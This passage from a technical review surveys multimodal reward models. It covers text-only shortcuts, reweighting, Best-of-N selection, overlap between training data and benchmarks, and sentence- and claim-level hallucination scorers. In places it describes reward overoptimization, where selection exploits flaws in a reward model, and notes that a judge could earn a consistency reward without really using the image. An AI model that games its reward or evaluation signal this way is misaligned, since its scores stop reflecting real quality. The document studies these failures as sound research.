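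Li, Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical interpretation of the weight. Suppose the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. If both models predict as well as their inputs allow, the weight is about 1 ÷ (2 − ρ), which is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. The weights of real models fall outside that range, as the 0.2 in the example shows, because the text-only model can do better on a given pair than the model that is also given the image.

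Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered SFD in all six combinations. Accuracy on data of the same kind fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss is expected there, because shortcuts help on a test set that contains them. The gains on other data were 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion and 10.4 for the 8-billion.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

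The researchers also tested the reward models in Best-of-N selection. The original InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o graded the picks. MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench, which tests for hallucination in open-ended answers, with the image also given to the grader. MM-Vet tests general visual skills, and LLaVA-Bench tests helpfulness. Higher scores are better on all three.

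| Reward model | Weighting | MMHal-V | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no selection | – | 3.26 | 43.4 | 73.3 |
| Trained on VLFeedback | Ordinary | 3.70 | 49.0 | 80.5 |
| | Shortcut-aware | 3.74 | 50.2 | 84.7 |
| Trained on POVID | Ordinary | 3.43 | 46.7 | 69.6 |
| | Shortcut-aware | 3.71 | 47.3 | 73.8 |
| Trained on RLHF-V | Ordinary | 3.55 | 39.9 | 73.1 |
| | Shortcut-aware | 3.61 | 44.5 | 79.6 |

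POVID was made to teach models about hallucination, but the ordinary POVID model was the worst of the six at picking answers with less hallucination. Its picks gained 0.17 on MMHal-V over no selection, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary VLFeedback model, whose training data covers general quality. Reweighting raised the POVID model's gain to 0.45, so POVID's pairs do contain usable information about hallucination. The ordinary model mostly failed to learn it because the phrases were easier to learn.

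In the same table, reweighting added only 0.04 for VLFeedback and 0.06 for RLHF-V, and the researchers give no margins of error, so those two gains could be noise. The reweighted POVID model only matched an ordinary model trained on VLFeedback. GPT-4o was the only grader, and its bias toward informative answers may have affected the grades even though it was given the image.

Selecting answers with a reward model can also make results worse. Answers picked by the ordinary POVID model scored 3.7 points lower on LLaVA-Bench than answers with no selection, and those picked by the ordinary RLHF-V model scored 3.5 points lower on MM-Vet. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them will score well because of a flaw in the reward model, an effect known as reward overoptimization. Li, Wen and colleagues report that the reweighted models were less prone to this as the number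 of candidates grew.

### The same pattern in newer training sets

Newer data shows a similar gap. In *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained scalar-head reward models on several public datasets, one at a time. A model trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, where people ranked answers from a fixed set of models, scored 94.7% on that dataset's own benchmark and 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. Some drop was likely because VL-RewardBench is deliberately hard, but a model trained on 50,000 pairs from the researchers' own dataset scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and only 77.1% on MM-RLHF's benchmark. They attribute the gap to style, because the chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, and a reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote an answer.

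To avoid this, they pick one model at random for each question and have it write all the candidate answers. GPT-5.2, given the correct answer, scores the candidates twice, once together and once separately, and they keep a pair only if both scorings rank it in the same order. If every candidate is good, the model that wrote them answers again from a version of the image with added noise. This produces errors the model makes when the image is unclear, which should be closer to natural hallucinations than errors an editor inserts on request.

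In the opposite case, when every candidate is poor, a commercial model is given the correct answer and writes a better response, so the chosen and rejected answers again come from different sources. The researchers rotate among several commercial models to vary the style. Together, the two steps raised overall accuracy across three benchmarks from 76.1% to 76.9%, but they also increased the number of training pairs from 355,000 to 405,000, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the steps from that of the extra data.

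Adding unchecked public datasets (POVID, VLFeedback, RLAIF-V, MM-RLHF and a set of user votes) to the researchers' 470,000 preference pairs cut overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. Accuracy on MM-RLHF's own small benchmark rose from 84.7% to 92.9%, as expected if the model had learned patterns specific to that dataset. After automatic relabelling and filtering, the same datasets raised overall accuracy to 80.5%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the initial drop to noisy labels. Shortcuts probably contributed, but measuring how much would require a comparison with a text-only model.

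### Pairs that the wording cannot settle

Li, Fan and colleagues tried to make a reward model use the image by taking the rejected captions from different images. The model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below its untrained version. It only had to match topics, since a caption about a dog is easy to reject beside a photograph of horses, and it also became more sensitive to length. Training on captions with a changed fact about the same image gave a score of 58.2%.

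Their later models, which train only a linear head on a frozen network, can be checked directly for the POVID problem. The researchers edited captions without making them false and tested whether the head still preferred the original. The 2-billion-parameter version did so 51.2% of the time, which suggests it had not learned to spot editing. The 8-billion-parameter version did so only 29.1% of the time, so it tended to prefer the edited text.

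The edits also reintroduced a length difference. Some of them drop or replace sentences, which makes the rejected captions about 5% shorter on average. On the safety and bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, where length correlates with the label, the smaller head scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. The two heads had learned to score length in opposite directions from the same kind of pairs, so a developer can't predict the direction of a shortcut from the data alone.

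A head that detects inserted errors may still not help with real ones. Li, Fan and colleagues tested scorers on pools of 16 model-written captions, and every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. But using the heads to choose the best of the 16 did not reduce the share of captions with invented objects. Telling a caption from its damaged copy is much easier than picking the most accurate of several different captions.

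One way to keep a reward model from relying on text alone is to pair the same two answers with two versions of an image. For example, "four cars" is the chosen answer for the original photograph, and "six cars" is the chosen answer for a copy edited to show six. Each answer is right once and wrong once, so no pattern in the wording can predict the label. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, used the equivalent method for reward models that judge generated images. These models are biased toward good-looking images, and adding pairs that share one image and differ only in the text reduced the bias.

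During training, *MJ1* rewards a judge when its verdict reverses after its inputs are swapped. The paper acknowledges that a judge could in principle earn this reward without using the image. For instance, if only the answers are swapped, a judge that always picks the longer one will reverse its verdict every time. The paper argues that this consistency is harder to fake because MJ1 writes its observations before its verdict.

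Rewards based on edited images have a different weakness, which *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* analyzes formally. The paper scores a judge by how often its verdict changes when an edit to the image makes a false claim true, minus how often it changes when the image is only re-encoded. A judge that can't detect the edit scores 0, as does one that ignores the image, so a training signal built the same way would treat the two alike.

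The researchers therefore add a second test on the unedited image, which checks whether the judge rates correct reasoning above a copy with one false visual claim. Across nine judges, the typical one responded to only about half of the edits to details that it could read in the original image. In the clearest case, Llama-3.2-Vision caught the false claim in all 22 science questions but scored 0 on the edited images. Another of the nine, a trained reward model called VisualPRM-8B, averaged 0.85 on the unedited images and 0.57 on the edited ones. Training or discarding judges by the edited-image score alone would penalise some that do use the picture.

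## How the mix of training data changes hallucination scores

Reward models get their examples of hallucination mainly from the same datasets that teach them text-only shortcuts. As developers trained on more of these examples, hallucination went from a weak category on VL-RewardBench to the strongest one for most reward models. Without any training as a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks the better answer in 42.0% of the benchmark's hallucination pairs. BaseReward, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues built from the same model, picks it in 92.2%. The gains on other tests are much smaller, so part of the improvement probably comes from training on the same datasets the test was drawn from.

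### Scores by category

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained as a judge | 43.4% | 42.0% | 63.0% | Hallucination |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0% | 50.5% | 57.6% | General |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7% | 62.5% | 62.9% | Hallucination |
| UnifiedReward | 45.9% | 66.6% | 64.0% | General |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | Reasoning |
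| R1-Reward | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | General |
| BaseReward | 68.6% | 92.2% | 81.8% | General |
| DT2IT-MRM (2026) | 63.0% | 91.3% | 76.7% | General |
| GPT-5.2, untrained as a judge | 52.5% | 71.8% | 76.7% | General |

The scores for Skywork-VL Reward, R1-Reward, BaseReward and DT2IT-MRM come from their developers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues list the figures for MM-RLHF-Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who built DT2IT-MRM, also tested UnifiedReward and GPT-5.2.

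Hallucination is the highest-scoring category for five of the seven trained reward models. It is the lowest for only one, IXC-2.5-Reward, by 0.4 points. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran that model for their Skywork paper, it scored higher on hallucination (65.3%) than on reasoning (60.4%).

Two of the high scores are doubtful. Weighting each category score by its number of pairs should reproduce a model's overall accuracy. For BaseReward this gives 86.1%, but the paper reports 82.2%. For R1-Reward it gives 77.2%, against a reported 71.9%. The figures for Skywork-VL Reward and DT2IT-MRM match their reported overall accuracy.

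Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found a more serious problem with R1-Reward. Its developers always showed it the chosen answer first, so a habit of picking the first answer would have raised its score. In the new run, R1-Reward scored 57.5% on hallucination instead of 85.7%. The new score may be too low, because R1-Reward often repeats itself until no verdict can be read from its output. But the 85.7% was also used in the comparison where reinforcement learning lifted a generative critic above a scalar head on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so that advantage is now uncertain.

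### What the models trained on

IXC-2.5-Reward learned from labels produced by GPT-4o and automatic answer checks, and MM-RLHF-Reward learned from human rankings of answers. UnifiedReward's data also includes judgments of generated images. R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs come from public datasets, including RLAIF-V and POVID. The table shows how much of the training data for five other models came from datasets designed to teach about hallucination. The five include M-Judger, a generative critic from Chen, Yao and colleagues, and the joint-scoring model from Yang and colleagues.

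| Model | Training data | Hallucination sets and their share | Text-only share | Check for overlap with VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 190,000 pairs | RLAIF-V, about 25% before filtering | About 30% | None described |
| BaseReward | 2.8 million pairs | RLAIF-V, about 3% | About 20% | None described |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 436,000 samples | RLAIF-V and POVID, 19% | 48% | None described |
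| M-Judger | 142,000 pairs | RLAIF-V and POVID, 22% | About 20% | Removed overlapping questions |
| DT2IT-MRM | 929,000 pairs | RLAIF-V and POVID, at most 11% | None | Removed overlapping samples |

The shares are minimums for some models. For example, BaseReward's data also contains R1-Reward's 200,000 pairs, which include additional hallucination pairs. Even so, the share does not predict the score, since BaseReward has the smallest share in the table and the highest hallucination score.

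Comparing models from different papers cannot show what the data contributed, because the base model, training method and test setup also differ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a second BaseReward on the same 2.8 million pairs but started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, and it scored 84.8% on hallucination instead of 92.2%. A scalar-head model trained on R1-Reward's pairs scored 56.0% on hallucination in the paper by Zhang, Lu and colleagues and 78.4% in the BaseReward paper. The macro average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without reward training is 49.5% in Wang, Wang and colleagues' table and 66.7% in Yang and colleagues'. Experiments within a single paper that change only the data are better evidence.

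### One dataset at a time

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same scalar-head design on one dataset at a time, always starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column gives accuracy on the general correctness pairs of Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench hallucination | VL-RewardBench general | Multimodal RewardBench correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4% | 71.7% | 61.2% |
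| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5% | 80.0% | 62.3% |
| R1-Reward's pairs | 200,000 | 78.4% | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Tulu-3 (text only) | 65,000 | 60.4% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| Olmo-2 (text only) | 378,000 | 57.6% | 72.5% | 67.6% |
| Ultra-Hard (text only) | 63,000 | 62.6% | 56.9% | 63.4% |
| Several small text sets | 63,000 | 61.6% | 75.5% | 68.9% |

Training on RLAIF-V alone brought hallucination accuracy above 92%, about 30 points higher than training on any of the text-only sets. But on the correctness pairs, the RLAIF-V model did worse than all four text-only models. If it had learned a general ability to find false statements about an image, it should have had some advantage there too. However, the correctness pairs also contain factual and reasoning errors, which may hide a small gain in spotting visual ones.

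Models that saw only text pairs during reward training still scored about 60% on hallucination pairs, compared with 42.0% for the untrained model. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained model wrote its verdicts and the trained models output scores. The text pairs may have taught the models to compare answers in general, or only to distrust some kinds of wording.

Training on MMPR, the collection from which Park and colleagues took correct answers to edit, produced the highest hallucination score of all, although Chen, Yao and colleagues classify MMPR as reasoning data. Its size may be part of the reason. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a sample of 337,000 MMPR pairs, and it scored 70.9% overall on VL-RewardBench. The category scores for the full two million pairs imply an overall score of about 84%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also used a different base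 model, so size alone does not explain the gap.

### Human, AI-ranked and injected-error data

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared public datasets labeled in different ways. For each dataset, they trained one model on it and a control model on the same number of their own pairs. The table gives overall accuracy.

| Training data | Source of the labels | Pairs | VL-RewardBench (own data) | Multimodal RewardBench (own data) |
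|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | People ranked whole answers | 50,000 | 51.2% (75.9%) | 75.7% (78.0%) |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V rated whole answers | 317,000 | 63.4% (77.9%) | 74.9% (79.1%) |
| MMPR | Comparison with a known final answer | 337,000 | 70.9% (77.7%) | 64.4% (78.8%) |
| RLAIF-V | An open model checked each claim | 83,000 | 77.9% (76.3%) | 71.9% (79.1%) |

The public datasets rank in almost opposite order on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. Training on MM-RLHF gave the worst result on VL-RewardBench and the best on Multimodal RewardBench. RLAIF-V was the only public dataset to beat the researchers' own data on VL-RewardBench, but it trailed that data by 7.2 points on Multimodal RewardBench.

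Rankings of whole answers reward accuracy about the image only indirectly, whereas RLAIF-V's claim checks train a model more directly on false claims. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the open model that checks the claims limits the quality of RLAIF-V's labels.

MMPR's labels depend on the final result, so an answer that miscounts the cars of a train but still reaches the right result can be the chosen one. This makes MMPR's high hallucination score in the BaseReward paper harder to explain.

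Labels in human-corrected data are the most closely tied to visual errors, but this data is scarce. None of the large 2025 and 2026 mixes was published with an experiment that removes RLHF-V.

Training with injected errors can produce high scores on VL-RewardBench, even though editing leaves traces in the wording. MR. Judge, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained with injected errors, scored 83.2% on hallucination and 61.4% on reasoning.

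### Adding hallucination data to a larger mix

Chen, Yao and colleagues trained six base models on the same 142,000 pairs. They list RLAIF-V and POVID as the hallucination data in the mix. Their table gives overall accuracy before and after training. They left the safety questions out of Multimodal RewardBench.

| Base model | VL-RewardBench | Gain | Multimodal RewardBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
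| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 39.9% → 72.6% | 32.6 | 57.0% → 62.3% | 5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.1% → 75.6% | 24.5 | 63.3% → 66.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.3% → 70.1% | 14.8 | 56.2% → 59.9% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.8% → 75.9% | 14.2 | 63.0% → 64.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% → 77.2% | 13.2 | 65.7% → 65.4% | −0.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 75.9% → 81.6% | 5.7 | 62.3% → 63.5% | 1.2 |

Every model improved more on VL-RewardBench than on Multimodal RewardBench. LLaVA-1.6-7B gained the most, partly because Li, Wei and colleagues had used a version of it to choose VL-RewardBench's difficult pairs, which made its starting score unusually low. UnifiedReward gained the least, probably because it had already trained on preference pairs. The experiment changes the whole mix at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the 22% of the data that targets hallucination.

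Adding reasoning data had no such effect. The researchers mixed in another 13,000 pairs of correct and faulty reasoning, generated by a search over possible solution steps. Qwen3-VL-8B's VL-RewardBench score fell from 77.2% to 76.8%, and the changes for the other five models ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6.

Yang and colleagues found the same split. When they trained on all 436,000 samples instead of a 73,000-sample subset, their model's VL-RewardBench macro average rose from 62.1% to 82.2%, while its Multimodal RewardBench score fell from 73.8% to 73.2%. The full dataset is larger and may also have a different composition, so the extra hallucination pairs are only one possible cause.

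Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added five public datasets to 470,000 pairs of their own in two rounds. They first added relabelled and filtered versions of RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, and accuracy rose from 79.1% to 82.1% on VL-RewardBench and from 79.3% to 79.4% on Multimodal RewardBench. The second round, with MM-RLHF and user votes from WildVision, raised the VL-RewardBench score to 83.5%. Without relabelling and filtering, the same five datasets lowered that score from the original 79.1% to 77.9%, so including POVID and RLAIF-V does not guarantee a better score even on VL-RewardBench, which draws on them.

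### Text-only pairs in the mix

BaseReward's training mix contains both image data (RLAIF-V, MMPR and R1-Reward's pairs) and the four text-only sets. Its hallucination score of 92.2% is no higher than that of the model trained on RLAIF-V alone, and 3.3 points lower than that of the model trained on MMPR alone. But its reasoning score is 81.8%, compared with 55.4% to 68.6% for the three models trained only on image data. Its score for general correctness on Multimodal RewardBench, 65.7%, is lower than that of two of the text-only models.

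Text-only pairs may help with reasoning and safety, which a model can often judge from the wording. They are not necessary for a high hallucination score, since DT2IT-MRM reached 91.3% without training on any. Wang, Wang and colleagues do not report Skywork-VL Reward's hallucination score before they added text-only pairs.

### Overlap with the benchmark

VL-RewardBench takes its hallucination pairs from POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, according to its project page, *VLRewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A model trained on all of RLAIF-V was therefore probably trained on some of the test pairs, with mostly matching labels.

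Training and test data can also overlap indirectly. LLaVA-Critic's training data contains 5,700 pairs from RLHF-V, and both Skywork-VL Reward and Yang and colleagues' model use that data. Searching either model's list of sources for the name RLHF-V would miss these pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues removed identical and very similar pairs from their own sources, which prevents repeated training examples but doesn't remove test pairs from the training data.

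Two teams did remove overlap between their training data and the benchmarks. Chen, Yao and colleagues removed training questions that also appear in the benchmarks, naming POVID and RLAIF-V as examples. This is stricter than removing identical pairs, because it also removes training examples that have the same question as a test item but different answers. It would miss examples that have the same image but a new question, unless they also matched images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report removing "overlapping samples" but do not say whether they compared images, questions or complete pairs.

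Even after duplicates are removed, the training data and the benchmark can still contain answers written in the same way. If the benchmark includes the POVID pair whose rejected caption adds fishing poles to a boat, a developer can delete that pair from the training data. But thousands of other POVID pairs remain, and GPT-4V wrote their rejected answers following the same instructions. A reward model that has learned how GPT-4V typically describes invented objects can rank the boat captions correctly without having seen them or checking the photograph.

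The available results suggest that exact duplicates are the smaller problem. The benchmark's 749 hallucination pairs are less than 1% of the roughly 105,000 pairs in the three source datasets, and most developers train on the data for only a few passes. The RLAIF-V model from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues scored 77.9% overall, close to the 80.0% implied by the category scores for the version from Zhang, Yang and colleagues. If the first team removed test pairs before that run and the second did not, memorised pairs explain little of either score. However, the two versions use different base models, which could hide an effect of memorisation.

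M-Judger gained 6 to 33 points after Chen, Yao and colleagues had removed the overlapping questions, so repeated questions can't explain the gains. The model may have learned to recognize the style of the rejected answers, or it may have become better at detecting the kinds of hallucinations in these datasets. Separating the two explanations would require training one model with RLAIF-V, POVID and RLHF-V and another with equally many hallucination pairs from other sources, then comparing their hallucination scores.

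Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on their own 337,000 single-image pairs, with none from the three datasets that supplied the hallucination test pairs. It scored 77.7% overall. If its general and reasoning accuracy matched the final DT2IT-MRM's, its hallucination accuracy was about 82%. A model can therefore do well on the hallucination pairs without training on their sources, although the final model, which also trained on RLAIF-V and POVID, scored 91.3% on them.

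### Tests built from other sources

Two areas of Multimodal RewardBench test visual accuracy. The table compares them with the hallucination scores on VL-RewardBench.

| Model | VL-RewardBench hallucination | General correctness, long answers | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.5% | 61.7% | 76.8% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 62.5% | 60.7% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 60.7% | 85.9% |
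| Skywork-VL Reward | 80.0% | 67.9% | 85.3% |
| BaseReward | 92.2% | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 91.3% | 79.5% | 89.1% |

BaseReward scores almost 30 points higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on hallucination but only 5 points higher on long answers. DT2IT-MRM, by contrast, has by far the best result on long answers, possibly because of how its training data was labeled. GPT-5.2, given the correct answer for comparison, scored each training answer on several criteria, including accuracy, which the instructions define by the number of hallucinations.

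M-JudgeBench tests visual errors more directly, with pairs unrelated to POVID, RLAIF-V or RLHF-V. On the subtask in which a model altered one visual detail of a solution, UnifiedReward scored 83.5% and R1-Reward 79.8%, against 54.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was not trained as a judge. Preference training therefore seems to help on new material, at least with inserted errors. But the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.3%, also without training as a judge. Chen, Yao and colleagues take the weak results of specialised judges across their benchmark as a sign that these models overfit their preference data.

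Yang and colleagues built another independent test from questions that users had asked about their own images. People ranked the answers, and a judge has to pick the best of four. Training raised Molmo2-4B's accuracy from 61.7% to 62.5% on this test and from 59.6% to 82.2% on VL-RewardBench. Their test has only 240 questions, on safety and reasoning as well as images. On the 80 visual questions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.2%, a difference of six answers.

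The order of the reward models changes again when they are used to train other models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used three reward models to rank answers for DPO training of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which scored 2.93 on MMHal-Bench beforehand. Its score rose to 3.18 with DT2IT-MRM's rankings, 3.11 with IXC-2.5-Reward's and 3.04 with Skywork-VL Reward's, although Skywork-VL Reward scores 17.5 points higher than IXC-2.5-Reward on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

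Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning and measured its score on a separate hallucination test. The model scored 43.1 before training, 45.4 after training with rewards from BaseReward, and 46.3 after training with a simple rule that gives a point when the answer matches the answer key. Combining the two rewards gave 47.5.

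## Scoring sentences and claims instead of whole responses

Some reward models give a whole answer one rating, however many statements it contains. Others score each sentence, phrase or claim separately, which makes a single error among accurate statements harder to miss.

### One false claim among ten

Suppose a long answer about the train photograph contains ten claims. Nine are true, and the tenth, that the train has six cars, is false. A short answer contains six claims, all true.

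| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 9 | 6 |
| False claims | 1 | 0 |
| Likely verdict of a judge that rewards detail | Better | Worse |
| Claims rejected in a claim-by-claim check | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a long answer makes nine true claims and one false one, while a short answer makes only true claims. A judge that scores whole answers weighs the nine true claims against the false one, and informativeness bias also favours the long answer. A scorer that checks each claim separately identifies the false one and ranks the short answer higher because of it.

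A single label also makes training less precise. If the long answer is the rejected one in a DPO pair, the loss pushes down the probability of its whole text, including the nine true claims. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) point out in *Beyond Seeing* that such a label also doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong attribute from an invented object at the centre of the answer. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take the most fine-grained approach in *TLDR*, training a reward model that labels every token.

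### Learning from spans that people marked

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) introduced M-HalDetect, an early dataset of this kind. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model from the same year, wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators marked each stretch of text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning an interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the vibrancy of urban life.

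The researchers then replaced InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier. Unlike a scalar head, it reads the hidden state at the end of every sentence, so one pass through the network labels them all. A sentence counted as inaccurate if any part of it was, and the classifier labelled 79.2% of sentences in held-out descriptions correctly. A version that labelled shorter segments reached 83.9%, but it was given the segment boundaries during the test. New answers don't come with those boundaries, so the team couldn't use this version to select answers.

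For Best-of-N selection, they averaged the sentence scores over each description. People then checked the selected descriptions of 50 images. The share of truthful content rose from 71% without selection to 87% with the best of 64, and fell to 53% with the worst of 64. Using the same scorer to pick the best of 16 descriptions from another model, mPLUG-OWL, raised that model's truthful share from 48% to 71%.

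Scorers trained on finer labels still learned shortcuts. A scorer with only two classes, accurate and inaccurate, gave very high scores to analysis, so it scored answers that interpret the scene above answers that describe it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that harmless commentary is easier to recognise than a true factual statement. Giving analysis its own class reduced the problem.

*FGAIF* (2024) also reads the hidden state at the end of each part of a sentence, but trains three reward models, one each for errors in object existence, attributes and relations.

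### Sentence labels from commercial models

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, got their sentence labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. For each faulty sentence, the label gives the kind of hallucination, a reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes a viewer's understanding of the scene). An open model is trained on these labels as a generative critic that writes the same judgments one sentence at a time. Another open model uses the critic's judgments to rewrite faulty answers, and each original and its rewrite form a preference pair.

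The detection step matters a great deal. Before training, 46.3% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object. Training on rewrites lowered this share to 42.1% when the rewrites were made without the detector's findings and to 5.3% when they were made with them. Training on pairs based on GPT-4V's coarser feedback lowered it to 17.0%, though those pairs may differ in other ways too.

Weighting each pair by severity accounted for only 1.4 points of the fall to 5.3%. When Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the released pairs, the share of descriptions with invented objects fell from 53.0% to 38.0% with severity weighting and to 37.7% with ordinary DPO.

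### RLAIF-V's yes-or-no questions

RLAIF-V, whose preference pairs appear in many of the training mixes, breaks the job into questions that a weaker checker can answer. Yu and colleagues describe three steps:

1. **Divide.** A language model splits the answer into single factual claims and leaves out opinions.
2. **Conquer.** The language model turns each claim into a question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open vision-language model sees the image and the question, and the method records the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
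3. **Combine.** A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

The same 34-billion-parameter checker did far worse when it scored whole answers. The table shows the share of pairs in which people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, and the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions that included an invented object after it trained on the pairs. Without this training, 54.5% of its descriptions included one.

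| Source of the labels | People agreed | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| 34B checker, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12B checker, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| 34B checker, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4V, whole answers (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The open checker's labels were almost useless for training when it judged whole answers, but better than GPT-4V's when the answers were split. This is probably because each question directs the checker to one detail. Consistent with this, Park and colleagues' judges often misjudged an answer but correctly answered a direct question about the same detail.

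### Scoring phrases while the model writes

The methods so far check finished answers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, score each phrase as the model writes it, because they found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates most often at the start of a phrase. Their scorer must be fast, so they built it on CLIP, a small model that converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers, which are similar when the text fits the image.

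The CLIP-based scorer is trained without human labels. LLaVA-1.5-7B first describes a set of images. To make it hallucinate more often, some images have added noise and some instructions invite speculation. The descriptions are split into phrases at punctuation and conjunctions, and the same model, now given the clean image, labels each phrase as accurate or hallucinated. The scorer learns from about 400,000 phrases labelled accurate and 40,000 labelled hallucinated, with less weight on uncertain labels.

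When a new phrase scores below a threshold, the answering model tries other first words. If that fails, it rewrites the phrase with a correction that reduces its reliance on text habits. On AMBER, which compares descriptions with a list of what each photograph contains, the method cut the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 7.8% to 3.9%. Starting the correction partway through a phrase gave 6.1%, which supports the idea that the first words matter most. Using an untrained CLIP model as the scorer gave 8.7%, which is worse than not using the method.

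### How well these scorers detect errors

The tests use different images and units of text, so the table allows comparison only within a test set.

| Scorer | Test set and unit | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | M-HalDetect, sentences | 79.2% | 78.4 |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | M-HalDetect, sentences | 72.0% | 81.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | MHaluBench, claims | 85.6% | 85.5 |
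| GPT-4V with visual tools | MHaluBench, claims | 81.9% | 81.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | MFHaluBench, segments | 87.3% | 88.2 |
| GPT-4V with two examples | MFHaluBench, segments | 63.3% | 74.4 |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues | AMBER HalDet, sentences | 80.5% | 88.7 |
| Open-CLIP, without the new training | AMBER HalDet, sentences | 75.0% | 84.7 |

GPT-4V's F1 of 74.4 on MFHaluBench overstates how well it detects hallucinations. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 90% of segments, although only about 54% of all segments contained a hallucination.

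The AMBER HalDet scores are harder to trust. The new scorer's accuracy, precision and recall imply that 87% of the sentences are in the test's positive class, presumably the accurate ones. Open-CLIP's figures imply 78%, and both percentages can't be right for the same test set. If 87% is right, a scorer that marked every sentence positive would be more accurate than the new scorer. The labels also came from AMBER's automatic tool, which mainly checks objects, so the test gives little evidence of whether the scorer can detect a wrong count, such as six cars instead of four.

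### MJ1: checking claims before a verdict

In *MJ1*, the judge checks claims itself but still gives one verdict on each pair of answers. Unlike BIRCH, it does not correct the answers before comparing them. It writes down its observations, lists the claims and verifies each one. In two further sections, it compares the answers on criteria such as accuracy and completeness, then gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

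The base model is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It first learned the format from example judgments and then trained with GRPO on this reward:

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correct verdict (0 or 1) + consistency (0 or 1)

To compute the consistency part, the researchers swap the two answers and the matching labels in the first three sections. They then delete the evaluation and scores and have the judge write them again. The judge earns the point if it still prefers the same answer, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first fails. Before the researchers added this reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second. Afterwards it chose the two nearly equally often.

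Like the rewards for earlier critics, this one doesn't check whether the written verification is correct.

The test was *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, in which Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (base model) | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
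| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

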